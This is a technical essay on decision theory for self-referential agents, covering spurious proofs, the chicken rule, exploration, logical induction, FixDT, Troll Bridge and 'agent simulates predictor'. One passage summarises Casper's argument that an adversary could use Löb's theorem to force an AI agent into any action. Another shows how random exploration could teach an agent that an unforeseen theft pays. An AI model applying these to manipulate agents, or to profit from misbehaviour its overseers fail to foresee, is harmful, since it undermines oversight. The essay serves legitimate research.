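In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce rejects both stages of Levi's argument. The bets show at most that an agent is certain of its action once it has finished deliberating. While it deliberates, its credence can take any value and change as it learns more about the options. An agent that is certain it won't do something may still have to treat it as a real option, because the certainty rests on its own decision, which it can revise. Alan Hájek argues similarly in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) that someone who is certain they will choose the red wine can still choose the white.

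Herrmann accepts the first reply but not the second. If an agent gives no probability to changing its mind, he argues, then its picture of the world includes a power that it expects never to matter. He thinks Levi is right about the moment when deliberation ends, and that an agent is still deliberating only while it has something relevant to learn. On his account, an agent controls an outcome if the outcome becomes more probable as the agent learns that it is more desirable. The agent therefore needs act probabilities to tell which events it controls.

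The results about S don't settle this part of the dispute. A coherent probability gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, so it has no stages at which the agent knows more or less. The results also don't show that a program could have acted otherwise. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) offers a modest sense of "can" that suits agents whose behaviour we can predict from their design. In this sense, an action is available if the agent would have decided on it given different beliefs or desires. The second agent can therefore take the five dollars, since it would do so if they were worth more than the ten. But its source code contains the text of U(), so changing the payoffs gives us a different program, while the probability of 0.01 applies to the original.

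A weaker claim than Levi's is that deliberation limits prediction. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we have full information about it and it doesn't choose at random. The chicken rule is a clear case, because a sound S can't prove which action the agent takes, even from the complete text of the agent and its world. But the limit depends on how the predictor's axioms compare with the agent's, and it applies equally to the agent and to an outsider who reasons in S.

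#### Gaps in an agent's credences

Hájek's main complaint about the strong thesis is that it leaves gaps in an agent's beliefs. Its credences about an action would vanish when it began to deliberate and reappear when it stopped, although it had received no evidence to justify either change. The gaps would also spread to related beliefs. If a man knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he could have no credence about whether she will worry until he decides. Onlookers could predict his choice, although he has more evidence about his own mind than they do.

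Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps in an agent's credences are common. For example, a detective was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now walking around the garden thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new one yet. Deliberation also takes time, so we should expect an agent to have a similar gap in its credences about its own action while it deliberates.

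They also give a deeper reason, taken from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. Someone asked "do you believe it is raining?" normally looks at the weather, not at their own mind. Similarly, a guest asked at breakfast "will you have toast?" answers by deciding. If the landlady then asks whether the guest expects to have toast today, she is only repeating the question. On this view, the deliberating person knows what they will do by making up their mind, which replaces predicting it from evidence. The digital assistant can still make the prediction, but it does not share responsibility for the decision.

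Vavova has also replied to Hájek. According to Herrmann, she argues that deliberation at least complicates prediction, as when a runner decides to run a marathon but has evidence that she may give up. The programs considered here have no such gap between deciding and acting, because the value A() returns is the action.

Liu and Price regard much of the dispute as verbal. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so he holds that agents have credences about their actions throughout deliberation. Ramsey and Levi would not call it a belief. Joyce agrees with them that an agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do while it is making up its mind, and that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. The agent that Nesov called fatalist acts on an argument of the same form, "I am provably going to do this, so I should". An agent with the chicken rule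 also responds to such evidence, because if it proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action.

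## Agents that condition on their own action

All the agents so far choose by what S proves. In a world too complicated or too random for proofs, an agent could instead compare the utilities it expects given each action:

E[U | A()=a] = Σ u × P(U()=u and A()=a) / P(A()=a)

The sum runs over the possible utilities u, and P is the agent's own coherent probability. An agent that takes the action with the highest value follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Conditioning keeps the main advantage of proof search. In Newcomb's problem, S proves that the prediction equals the choice, so conditioning on A()=1 also fixes the prediction. As long as both actions have positive probability, taking the big box alone is worth 1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth 1,000.

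In the five-and-ten problem, any positive probability of taking the ten dollars gives that action a value of exactly 10, because S proves "A()=2 implies U()=10". But if the agent is certain that it will take the five, then P(A()=2) is 0 and the formula gives 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The program must still compare some number with 5. If it fills in 0, it takes the five dollars, which confirms its certainty. This arbitrary value leads to the same error as the spurious proof, but without Löb's theorem.

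### Taking actions that seem too improbable

The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Taken literally, this rule leads to a paradox for an action that the agent would otherwise reject. If the action has probability 0, the agent takes it, so the probability should have been 1. The agent rejects the action at any other probability, in which case the probability should have been 0.

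Christiano's proposal avoids the paradox by letting an agent know its own probabilities to within any given margin of error, but not exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* concerns a probability distribution of this kind that a program can approach through successive guesses.

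Benson-Tilsen remarks that in this framework the rule may force the actions to have only infinitesimal probability. To see why, suppose that the agent gives a positive probability to "P(A()=a) is exactly 0". In every complete theory that contains this sentence, the rule makes the agent take a, so P(A()=a) is positive. The agent is then certain that it is positive, which contradicts the supposition. The agent must therefore be certain that P(A()=a) is not exactly 0.

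But this certainty doesn't make the probability positive. If P(A()=a) is 0, the proposal requires only that the agent be certain that it is below 0.1, below 0.01 and so on. A complete theory can include all of these bounds and also the statement "P(A()=a) is greater than 0". Such a theory has "infinite" numbers, like those that code the supposed proof of 0=1 in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Their reciprocals are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. So the agent believes the action has an infinitesimal probability when P(A()=a) is actually 0.

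A ratio of two infinitesimals can still be an ordinary number. In the five-and-ten problem, this ratio gives the ten dollars their proper value if the agent is certain that its own probabilities are coherent and respect the theorems of S. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a world where this certainty isn't enough. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.1", so that P(G) has to be 0.1. Action 1 pays 5. Action 2 pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it should be worth 9. But the framework seems to allow an agent that never takes action 2 and believes that, if it did, G would more likely than not be true, which makes action 2 look worth less than 5.

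We can't remove this possibility by requiring accurate self-knowledge under the supposition that the agent takes action 2. A reply under the post explains that the agent would then know, under that supposition, that action 2 is not the best action by its own estimates. Since the agent takes only the best action, the supposition would be contradictory. The reply also considers an agent that doesn't condition on its action and instead evaluates a given payoff function at each action, which leads back to the equilibria of classical game theory, including mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

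A stronger rule is to take any action whose probability is below a fixed positive ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent takes the five dollars exactly when the probability of doing so is below 0.01. As with the earlier threshold of 30%, the probability has to equal the threshold, so the agent gives taking the ten dollars probability 0.99. This number comes from the agent's program, whereas the chicken-rule agent's 0.99 came from someone's doubts about ZFC.

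Both actions now have well-defined values, though the agent has a 1% chance of taking the five. These values can still be wrong. In the world with G, a coherent agent can be certain of G given that it takes action 2, because it takes action 2 with probability only 0.01 and G has probability 0.1. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* raises the more general concern that conditional estimates may be nonsensical for an act that the agent almost certainly won't take.

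### Random exploration

Real hardware makes errors, so a real agent is never quite certain of its action. Demski and Garrabrant show why this uncertainty doesn't help much. Their agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would have many other bad effects, so the agent expects disaster if it goes right, whatever lies along that path. Now suppose that an agent would take ten dollars instead of five only because of a hardware fault, and that the fault also makes it lose the money nine times out of ten. The agent then estimates that taking the ten is worth $1, so it keeps taking the five.

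An agent can explore deliberately, with a small chance of trying each action at random, instead of relying on accidents. If it faces similar problems often enough, it sees what each action yields. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case irrelevant to its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant note that a rule against being too sure of one's action is a good way to keep exploration unpredictable, so the ε rule above is a form of exploration.

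An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and won't hire a thief, but may fail to foresee a single random theft, or may excuse it as an anomaly. The agent could therefore learn from exploring that stealing is profitable, although an agent that stole by choice would not get the job.

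Newcomb's problem shows the difference in numbers. Suppose that the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and that each run independently departs from the agent's intended action with probability 0.01. The agent knows what it intends:

| Intended action | Value given the big box alone | Value given both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The big box alone | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Both boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

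Once the agent knows its intention, its actual action gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 in each row. The agent settles on both boxes and earns about 11,000 on average, while an agent that settled on only the big box would earn about 990,000. Slepnev foresaw this failure when he objected to random actions.

### Conditional oracles

In the five-and-ten problem, even the slightest probability of taking the ten dollars corrects the belief that sustains the wrong choice. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses this fact to rule out that belief without making the agent explore.

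The post considers a finite set of programs that can use random numbers and call an oracle. The agent asks the oracle which action gives it the better chance of winning, conditional on taking that action. The oracle is itself random, and its answers must be correct about the probabilities that result from the programs' use of it. This requirement is too weak on its own. If the agent never takes the ten dollars, the question about taking them has no correct answer, so the oracle may give any answer, including one that keeps the agent from taking them.

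To close the gap, the post looks at nearby distributions over oracles. A distribution is "fully mixed" if it gives every possible oracle some positive probability. The agent then takes each action with positive probability, because some oracle recommends it. Roughly, a distribution Q is acceptable if there are two sequences that both tend to Q:

- Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, all of them fully mixed
- R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, where the oracles in Rₙ answer correctly about Qₙ

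The exact definition also allows averages of such limits, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that an acceptable Q exists.

Suppose that taking the ten dollars counts as winning and taking the five counts as losing. In every Qₙ, the chance of winning is 1 given the ten dollars and 0 given the five, so the oracles in Rₙ and in the limit Q always recommend the ten. The agent takes the ten dollars with probability 1 and never has to take the five to explore. The method also suits Newcomb's problem, because the small deviations are in the oracle. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the copy asks the oracle the same question and gets the same answer, so the prediction deviates together with the choice.

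The post compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, where a strategy must remain a best reply when the other players make mistakes with very small probability. The method's weakness is that it also takes account of implausible mistakes. To handle three actions, the post splits the agent into two parts that each choose between two options. Its author later found that this can fail. Suppose the first part either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which takes either 1/2 or 1. The first part passes control and the second takes 1/2, because in the nearby distributions the first part tends to take 0 in exactly those cases where the second would take 1. If the first part takes 0 in nine out of ten of those cases, choosing 1 yields only 0.1 on average. In the limit the first part never takes 0, but the second still avoids 1 because of what happens in the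 nearby distributions. The author considered this a serious problem for sequences of decisions and for several players with a common goal, and suggested that oracles with more than two possible answers could fix it.

As another oddity, the author notes in a comment that a conditional-oracle agent judges a rejected action by what happens in worlds where the oracle is slightly wrong about itself.

### Pricing the action with logical induction

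A coherent P already assigns probability 1 to every theorem, which no real reasoner can do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method that revises its probabilities as it learns more theorems. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of theorems, which on day n might contain every sentence with a PA proof of at most n characters.

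Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the current prices. They must compute their orders in time polynomial in n, and the orders must vary continuously with the prices. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some bound while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if "1+1=2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices converge and that their limits form a coherent probability.

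"Logical Induction" also proves that if S neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price dropped below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 1/4, and so on, risking at most $1 in total. Some assignment of truth values consistent with S would always make the sentence true and each share worth $1, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

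This result applies directly to the agent that follows the chicken rule and checks the five dollars first, because that agent takes the five dollars only if S is inconsistent. If S is Σ1-sound, the probability that the inductor assigns to "the agent takes the five" stays above 0 in the limit, and both conditional expectations are correct. The inductor's probability for Con(S) does not tend to 1, but for any computable function f, its probability on day n for "no proof of at most f(n) symbols yields a contradiction in S" does.

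However, that agent uses a halting oracle. An agent that reads the market's prices on a given day and acts on them is an ordinary program that halts, so S eventually proves what it does, and the limiting price of each action is 0 or 1. The theorem also doesn't rule out bad prices on the day the agent decides. We could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market would still be a logical inductor.

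Conditional prices have the same gap. Prices conditional on a sentence ψ form a logical inductor over S+ψ, but if S refutes ψ, S+ψ is inconsistent. Once the contradiction appears, there is no consistent assignment of truth values left for judging a trader's gains, so any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. The guarantee therefore fails for exactly the actions that S proves the agent will not take.

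When ψ has price 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set every price conditional on it to 1. They adopt this convention for mathematical convenience, but it would give an action with price 0 the highest possible expected utility. The agent would therefore take that action, much like Benson-Tilsen's agent when every list starts with the highest payoff. The convention would not apply to an action priced slightly above 0.

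Logical induction handles the ε rule well. Suppose the agent takes the five dollars on day n exactly if the market's price that day for the sentence "the agent takes the five dollars on day n" is below 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence tends to 0.01. The price stays so close to 0.01 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on, and the fraction of days on which the agent takes the five keeps returning close to 1%. To an efficient trader, the agent seems to explore at random, although its program is deterministic. An exact copy would explore on the same days, so this exploration doesn't break the link between prediction and choice in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't solve the security guard's problem, because the occasional theft can still surprise the interviewer.

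### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

The repairs so far assume that an agent first forms its probabilities and then uses them to choose an action. In Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", the agent's decision is which probabilities to adopt. The agent has a function f from probabilities to probabilities, where f(p) describes what would happen if the agent believed p. It may adopt only a fixed point, a p with f(p)=p, because believing any other p would make p inaccurate. Among the fixed points, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires f to be continuous so that a fixed point exists on a compact space of probabilities.

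An action is then an event that follows the agent's belief about it. In the five-and-ten problem, let x be the probability the agent assigns to taking the ten dollars, and build the agent to take them with probability x. Every x is a fixed point, and the expected payoff, 5+5x, is highest at x=1, so the agent settles there. It compares states of belief that would each be accurate if adopted, and never has to condition on an event of probability 0.

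The difficulty is learning f. Suppose the agent divides its trust equally between the true function, f(x)=x, and a false one, g(x)=x/2. The average is 3x/4, whose only fixed point is x=0, so the agent takes the five dollars. Both functions predicted this, so the agent has no reason to trust g any less and keeps taking the five dollars. Demski compares this to a trick in markets that use conditional bets to make decisions. A trader can bet heavily that some option will turn out badly. The market then rejects the option, which voids the bets and returns the trader's money without anyone testing the prediction.

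The agent can learn if its actuators amplify its beliefs. Suppose it almost always takes the ten dollars when x is well above 1/2. If the agent places a fifth of its trust in g, the best fixed point is about x=0.89. The agent then takes the ten dollars more often than it expected, which counts against g, and x rises towards 1. Demski calls such a fixed point attractive, because a belief near it leads to a result even closer to it. A repulsive fixed point has the opposite effect, so an agent that approaches it sees evidence against it. A later review of the post sketches how an agent could learn which of two systems it controls when the other is a fair coin, if the one it controls amplifies its beliefs. The reviewer saw no harm in choosing only among attractive fixed points.

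Demski worries that the attractive fixed points may be the bad ones. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week about 5% more banks fail than it forecast, so honest forecasters keep raising their numbers, and more banks fail. The network could report 10% less than it expects, but its viewers could learn to add the 10% back.

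## Where the repaired agent still loses

An agent protected against spurious proofs can still earn less than a much simpler program. This happens when the payoff depends on whether the agent's own formal system is consistent, or when a predictor foresees that the agent will work out the prediction before choosing.

### A payoff that depends on consistency

The simplest such world comes from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the post that refuted the proof-length test for spurious implications. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 pays 5:

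```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA proves 0=1:        # the world asks the oracle
            return 0
        return 10
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

The agent runs a shortened descending search. It looks for only one proof, that action 1 yields 10, because action 2 clearly yields 5 and no other proof could make action 1 the better choice.

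Anyone who believes that PA is consistent would expect action 1 to pay 10, yet PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0". To see why, let Y be the sentence "A()=1 and U() is not 0", and reason from Y in PA:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10". PA can verify a "yes" from the oracle, so it also proves A()=1. Hence it proves U()=10, and therefore Y.
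3. A consistent theory stays consistent if we add one of its own theorems as an axiom, so PA+Y is consistent.

PA+Y therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes Y.

If PA also proved that action 1 yields 10, it would prove A()≠1. But the agent would then take action 1 and PA could prove that it does, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, while a program that always returns 1 gets 10. The calculation by levels gives the same result. The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where the payoff is 0.

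Step 2 is valid logic, but the post objects that it is "causally backwards" because it infers the success of the search from the action that the search caused. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects, we evaluate an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. The post finds no good counterpart of this operation for logical facts. It adds that even someone with doubts about PA would divide their belief between 10 and 0, so it is surprising for a theory of "what would happen if" to be certain of 0.

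### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents the same difficulty as a story. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and, less confidently, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as a contradiction in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10 and an explosion is worth −10. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worth 0.

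```
def U():
    if A() == 1:                 # cross
        if S proves 0=1:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0                     # wade

def A():
    for u in (10, 0):
        for a in (1, 2):
            if S proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                return a
    return 2
```

This is the descending search. It can leave out −10, because S proves that wading yields 0.

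Let X be the sentence "A()=1 implies U()=−10". To apply Löb's theorem we need S ⊢ □X → X. So we assume □X and A()=1, and derive U()=−10 inside S:

1. □(A()=1 → U()=−10). This is the assumption □X.
2. A()=1. This is the other assumption.
3. □(A()=1 → U()=10) or □(A()=1 → U()=0). The agent crosses only if it finds one of these.
4. □(A()≠1). Lines 1 and 3 give U() two different values if the agent crosses.
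5. □(A()=1 → U()=10). A false antecedent implies anything.
6. □(A()=1). By line 5, the agent's first question gets the answer "yes". S can verify this answer and so prove that the agent crosses.
7. □⊥. Lines 4 and 6.
8. U()=−10. The agent crosses and S is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge.

So S ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem S ⊢ X. Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is invalid in general, since "P implies Q" does not follow from "P implies (□Q → Q)". The argument above avoids the problem by dropping both assumptions before using the theorem.

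If S is consistent, the agent can't also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, so it wades. Soundness doesn't prevent this because X is true, since the agent doesn't cross, and if S were inconsistent, it would cross and the bridge would explode.

A consistency axiom helps against a given troll. Suppose the troll checks whether PA is consistent and the agent searches PA+1, which is PA with the axiom Con(PA). PA+1 proves directly from the text of U() that crossing yields 10, so the agent crosses safely. But the troll could check PA+1 instead. The derivation uses only the derivability conditions, which PA+1 also satisfies, so PA+1 then proves that crossing yields −10. If these systems are sound, the results are:

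| The troll checks | Agent searches PA | Agent searches PA+1 | Agent searches PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | wades, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, 10 |
| PA+1 | wades, 0 | wades, 0 | crosses, 10 |

For a given troll, every agent that crosses gets the same payoff. Each troll's version of the problem is therefore provably extensional, and Fallenstein's optimality theorem guarantees that some PA+n is strong enough for it, though no single n is strong enough for every troll.

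A commenter objected that the argument depends on the agent's default action. If an agent crosses whenever its search fails, its crossing does not show that S is inconsistent. (In the program above the default makes no difference, because the search always stops at the proof that wading yields 0.) Demski replied that the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent falls back on its default. That would answer the complaint that the agent reasons as if it controlled PA's consistency, but the agent would still reject crossing because of a circular argument.

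### The same troll against an agent that weighs risks

Demski objects to a proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. He doesn't blame the agent for wading, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. His probabilistic version is meant to show that such certainty can lead to a plainly wrong choice.

Let P be a coherent probability that assigns 1 to whatever S proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. The agent follows three rules:

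- If crossing has probability 0, cross.
- If wading has probability 0, wade.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and wade if there is a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge exactly if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose again, inside S, that X is provable and that the agent crosses. If crossing had positive probability, its expected utility would be −10, because P respects the proof of X, and the agent would have waded for 0 instead. So it must have crossed because of the first rule, in which case the bridge explodes. S therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. As long as crossing really has positive probability, the agent compares −10 with 0 and wades.

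The agent would still wade even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 instead of 10. Someone who was 99% sure of a safe crossing would then value crossing at about 9.9, and would cross. The agent may at first be equally confident that its first rule won't apply, but it becomes certain of an explosion once it supposes that it crosses. A similar belief about ZFC did no harm in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leaves the agent 10 worse off.

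Several commenters expected uncertainty about logic to solve the problem, since an uncertain agent would cross whenever the odds looked good. Demski answered that such an agent must still believe a statement once it sees a proof of it, and the proof of X is short. One commenter objected that "provable" must then mean "provable by this agent's search", so the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski agreed that the argument needs a version of the theorem for limited searches.

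Experience doesn't reliably help either. Suppose the agent faces the bridge many times and sometimes explores at random. Demski counts random exploration as another dumb reason to cross, because it serves much the same purpose as the chicken rule, so the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. If the agent knows that crossing provably yields −10, it crosses only when it explores or when crossing has probability 0. The bridge explodes in both cases, so the Löbian argument works as before. Demski claims that an agent based on logical induction might cross successfully for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing, but he omits the proof for this case.

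An ordinary reinforcement learner, which doesn't reason about proofs, can also learn to avoid the bridge if it has crossed only while exploring. But one that starts out confident enough crosses from the beginning and keeps crossing. Demski sees nothing wrong with how either learner reacts to its experience.

### Is it a mistake to stay off the bridge?

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent and the bridge would explode, and it therefore had better not cross.

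Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. A simple evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would make both the agent cross and the bridge explode. Demski thinks proof-based and evidential decision theory share a basic fault, because both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows, as if the agent had observed it.

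Demski also gives an example from chess, in which a player sees that exposing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players expose their queens and that poor players would botch the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. He thinks we should work out what a move leads to before we take it as a sign of stupidity, since otherwise a move can look insane only because we avoid it.

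The commenter replied that such caution can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several bad moves, should avoid lines that require precise play. Demski agreed, but said it is still circular to expect bad moves after an action if that expectation is the only reason to think the action bad. He allowed that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning circularly. It would never risk crossing without a proof of safety, so there is an independent reason to think it would cross only if its logic had failed. The probabilistic agent, however, could take a calculated risk, and he considers its reasoning "completely wrong".

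Another commenter argued that the agent is right about what kind of program it is, since anyone who saw a program with this source code start to cross should expect an explosion. A different commenter agreed that an onlooker should infer this but denied that the agent should use the inference to decide. Demski sees the crux as whether it is unreasonable for an agent to think that its action controls whether PA proves a contradiction.

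X is a theorem about the agent's program, so anyone who predicts that program should accept it. But X gives little guidance about crossing in general. If S is consistent, a program that always crosses gets 10, and so does a descending search with one more consistency axiom. The proof-based agent's refusal to cross is therefore reasonable given how it responds to proofs, but it gets a lower payoff than these other designs. This defence is weaker for the probabilistic agent, which was designed to take risks it could not prove safe.

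### Obeying or defying proofs about oneself

All of Demski's examples involve some version of the chicken rule, which creates a "catch-22": an agent without the rule is exposed to spurious proofs, but the troll can make an agent with the rule refuse to cross. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes this dilemma for an agent that receives a proof in S of what it will do. If the agent would obey any such proof, an adversary can use Löb's theorem to make it take any action, but if it would sometimes defy the proof, it fails at Troll Bridge. Casper is interested in weaknesses that even a very capable AI system might keep, because they would rarely matter outside situations designed to exploit them.

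In Casper's account, the troll defeats the defiant agent only if the agent's view of what would happen if it crossed must match what it can prove by assuming that it crosses. He follows Demski in dropping this requirement. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, but still judges by its earlier estimate of the risk. It may then cross for an ordinary reason, so the bridge need not explode. S can no longer derive □X → X, so the Löbian argument fails, and the agent never actually finds a proof that conflicts with its estimate.

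An agent's program determines how it would respond to a proof, and this affects which proofs exist. This answers a critic of the dilemma who thought there was no choice to make, because an agent will do whatever it is validly proven to do. Another critic noticed that an informal statement of the Troll Bridge argument had the agent assume the consistency of its own system, which it can't prove, and Casper reworded the argument. Line 7 of the derivation above proves an inconsistency from the two assumptions without relying on consistency.

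A reader also suggested that the agent could act on its proofs only 99.9% of the time, as a fallible machine would. This can block both Löbian arguments. Demski objects to loosening the link between proof and belief because tightening it normally improves an agent, for instance by preventing bets that are sure to lose. The proposal gives the agent no reason to make an exception here.

The second half of the dilemma is also less general than the first. The descending search that uses PA+1 would defy a proof that it won't cross, but it crosses safely when the troll checks PA. To defeat it, the troll must check a system at least as strong as the agent's own, or punish some other feature of how the agent decides.

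Dropping the requirement leaves open where the agent's estimates should come from. Demski wants the agent to learn them, so that they match what happens when it takes the action but need not follow from what it can prove. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges can then expect to cross this one. A commenter answered with a more demanding troll, which blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad (X). If X is provable and the agent crosses, it has ignored that proof and the bridge explodes, so Löb's theorem yields X for this agent too. Demski replied that this setup presupposes what is in dispute, because the troll punishes any agent whose estimates differ from its proofs. He argued that a fair troll should punish only reasoning that is bad by the standards of the agent's own theory.

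The same commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking, or erase its latest thoughts, when a line of reasoning looks harmful. Demski doubted that the agent could choose the right moment. The harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its beliefs had become reliable. Predictors create the same timing problem.

### An agent that computes its own prediction

In the usual Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows more about the agent than the agent knows about the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses the reverse case, called "agent simulates predictor", in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. The post quotes Gary Drescher's description of the problem and credits a formal model to Slepnev.

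In a version of this kind, the world fills the big box according to the predictor's program P():

```
def U():
    big = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:                 # the big box alone
        return big
    return big + 1000            # both boxes
```

The predictor P() searches S+Con(S), the agent's system S plus the axiom that S is consistent, for short proofs about the agent's action. It predicts whichever action it proves, and if it finds no proof, it predicts that the agent will take both boxes. A() is Slepnev's agent from 2010, with a proof-length limit high enough that its search of S includes a complete trace of P()'s run.

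The agent therefore proves what P() returns, which determines the amount b in the big box. In a few more steps, it proves that taking only the big box yields b and taking both boxes yields b+1,000. As long as S is consistent, this agent always receives at least the highest payoff it has found, as it did in the original Newcomb's problem. Here that payoff is at least b+1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever b is.

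The argument is short, and all it assumes about S is consistency, which the predictor has as an axiom. If the predictor can search proofs of this length, it proves that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the big box empty. The agent gets $1,000. A program that only returned 1 would get $1,000,000, because the predictor could immediately determine what it does.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* compares two cases with idealised agents and a predictor called Omega, which uses ZFC. In the first, the agent can prove that taking only the big box yields a million and can't prove that anything yields more, so it takes only the big box. In the second, the agent has a second-level oracle, which answers questions about provability in PA extended with every true sentence of the form "this program never halts". Omega can then prove that the agent takes both boxes whether Omega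 predicts one box or two, so it leaves the big box empty, and the more powerful agent takes both boxes.

The extra power hurts the agent because it lets the agent prove the prediction before choosing. In the original problem, each action implied its own prediction. Once S proves P()=2, both implications use that prediction, as they would for a causal decision theorist, so taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more.

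An agent that has computed the prediction is in much the same position as someone who can see into both boxes, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem that Casper describes. There, an agent that updates on what it sees takes both boxes, so the predictor never fills the big box. A() makes no observations, but the theorems it proves can have the same effect as observations.

It is debatable whether this counts against the agent. The payoff depends on what the predictor can prove, so the problem is not extensional and the optimality results for modal UDT don't apply to it. But agents are rewarded here for being easy to predict rather than for having a particular piece of source code, and being easy to predict is useful in dealing with anyone who has less computing power than the agent.

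### The game of numbers up to ten

In 2011 Slepnev described a game, later taken up by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a weaker player can exploit this. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes their statement of the rules. A human and an agent each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely.

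The human writes 9. The agent learns this by simulating the human, and its best reply is 1, since 0 would earn nothing and anything above 1 would push the total over 10. The human can choose 9 without simulating the agent, knowing only that the agent will find out the human's number and choose its best reply. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to keep the total down.

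Writing 9 would be risky if the human couldn't count on being simulated. The agent's ability to simulate the human removes that risk, because the agent can only take the human's number as fixed and adapt to it.

One reader thought an updateless agent should avoid this by always writing 5, so that a human who knew its policy would also write 5. This works if the agent chooses its policy before it learns the human's number and the human can tell that it has. An agent that first proves the human writes 9 will find that writing 5 yields nothing. So the agent needs a way to choose a policy before it has worked out everything it can.

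### Deciding before knowing too much

Nesov suggested that the agent in "agent simulates predictor" use only a small part of its computing power and decide quickly, so that the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. Early in its search, the agent would look for a proof that the predictor foresees one box if the agent takes one box. For a limited number of steps, a version of the chicken rule would keep the agent from proving the prediction outright. The agent could then predict the predictor only given its own choice. The suggestion had no general formalisation, and some readers couldn't follow how the rule was supposed to achieve this.

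Changing the predictor alone doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the predictor fills the big box if and only if it finds a short proof that the agent takes only that box. An agent that can trace the predictor's proof search still learns the result and takes both boxes. To avoid this, the agent would also have to restrict what it searches for.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) has the agent choose a policy, early in logical induction, for responding to what it proves later. If the agent later learns the prediction, it has already decided what to do with that knowledge. In Newcomb's problem, it could commit to taking only the big box, provided its early probabilities already connect its policy with the prediction.

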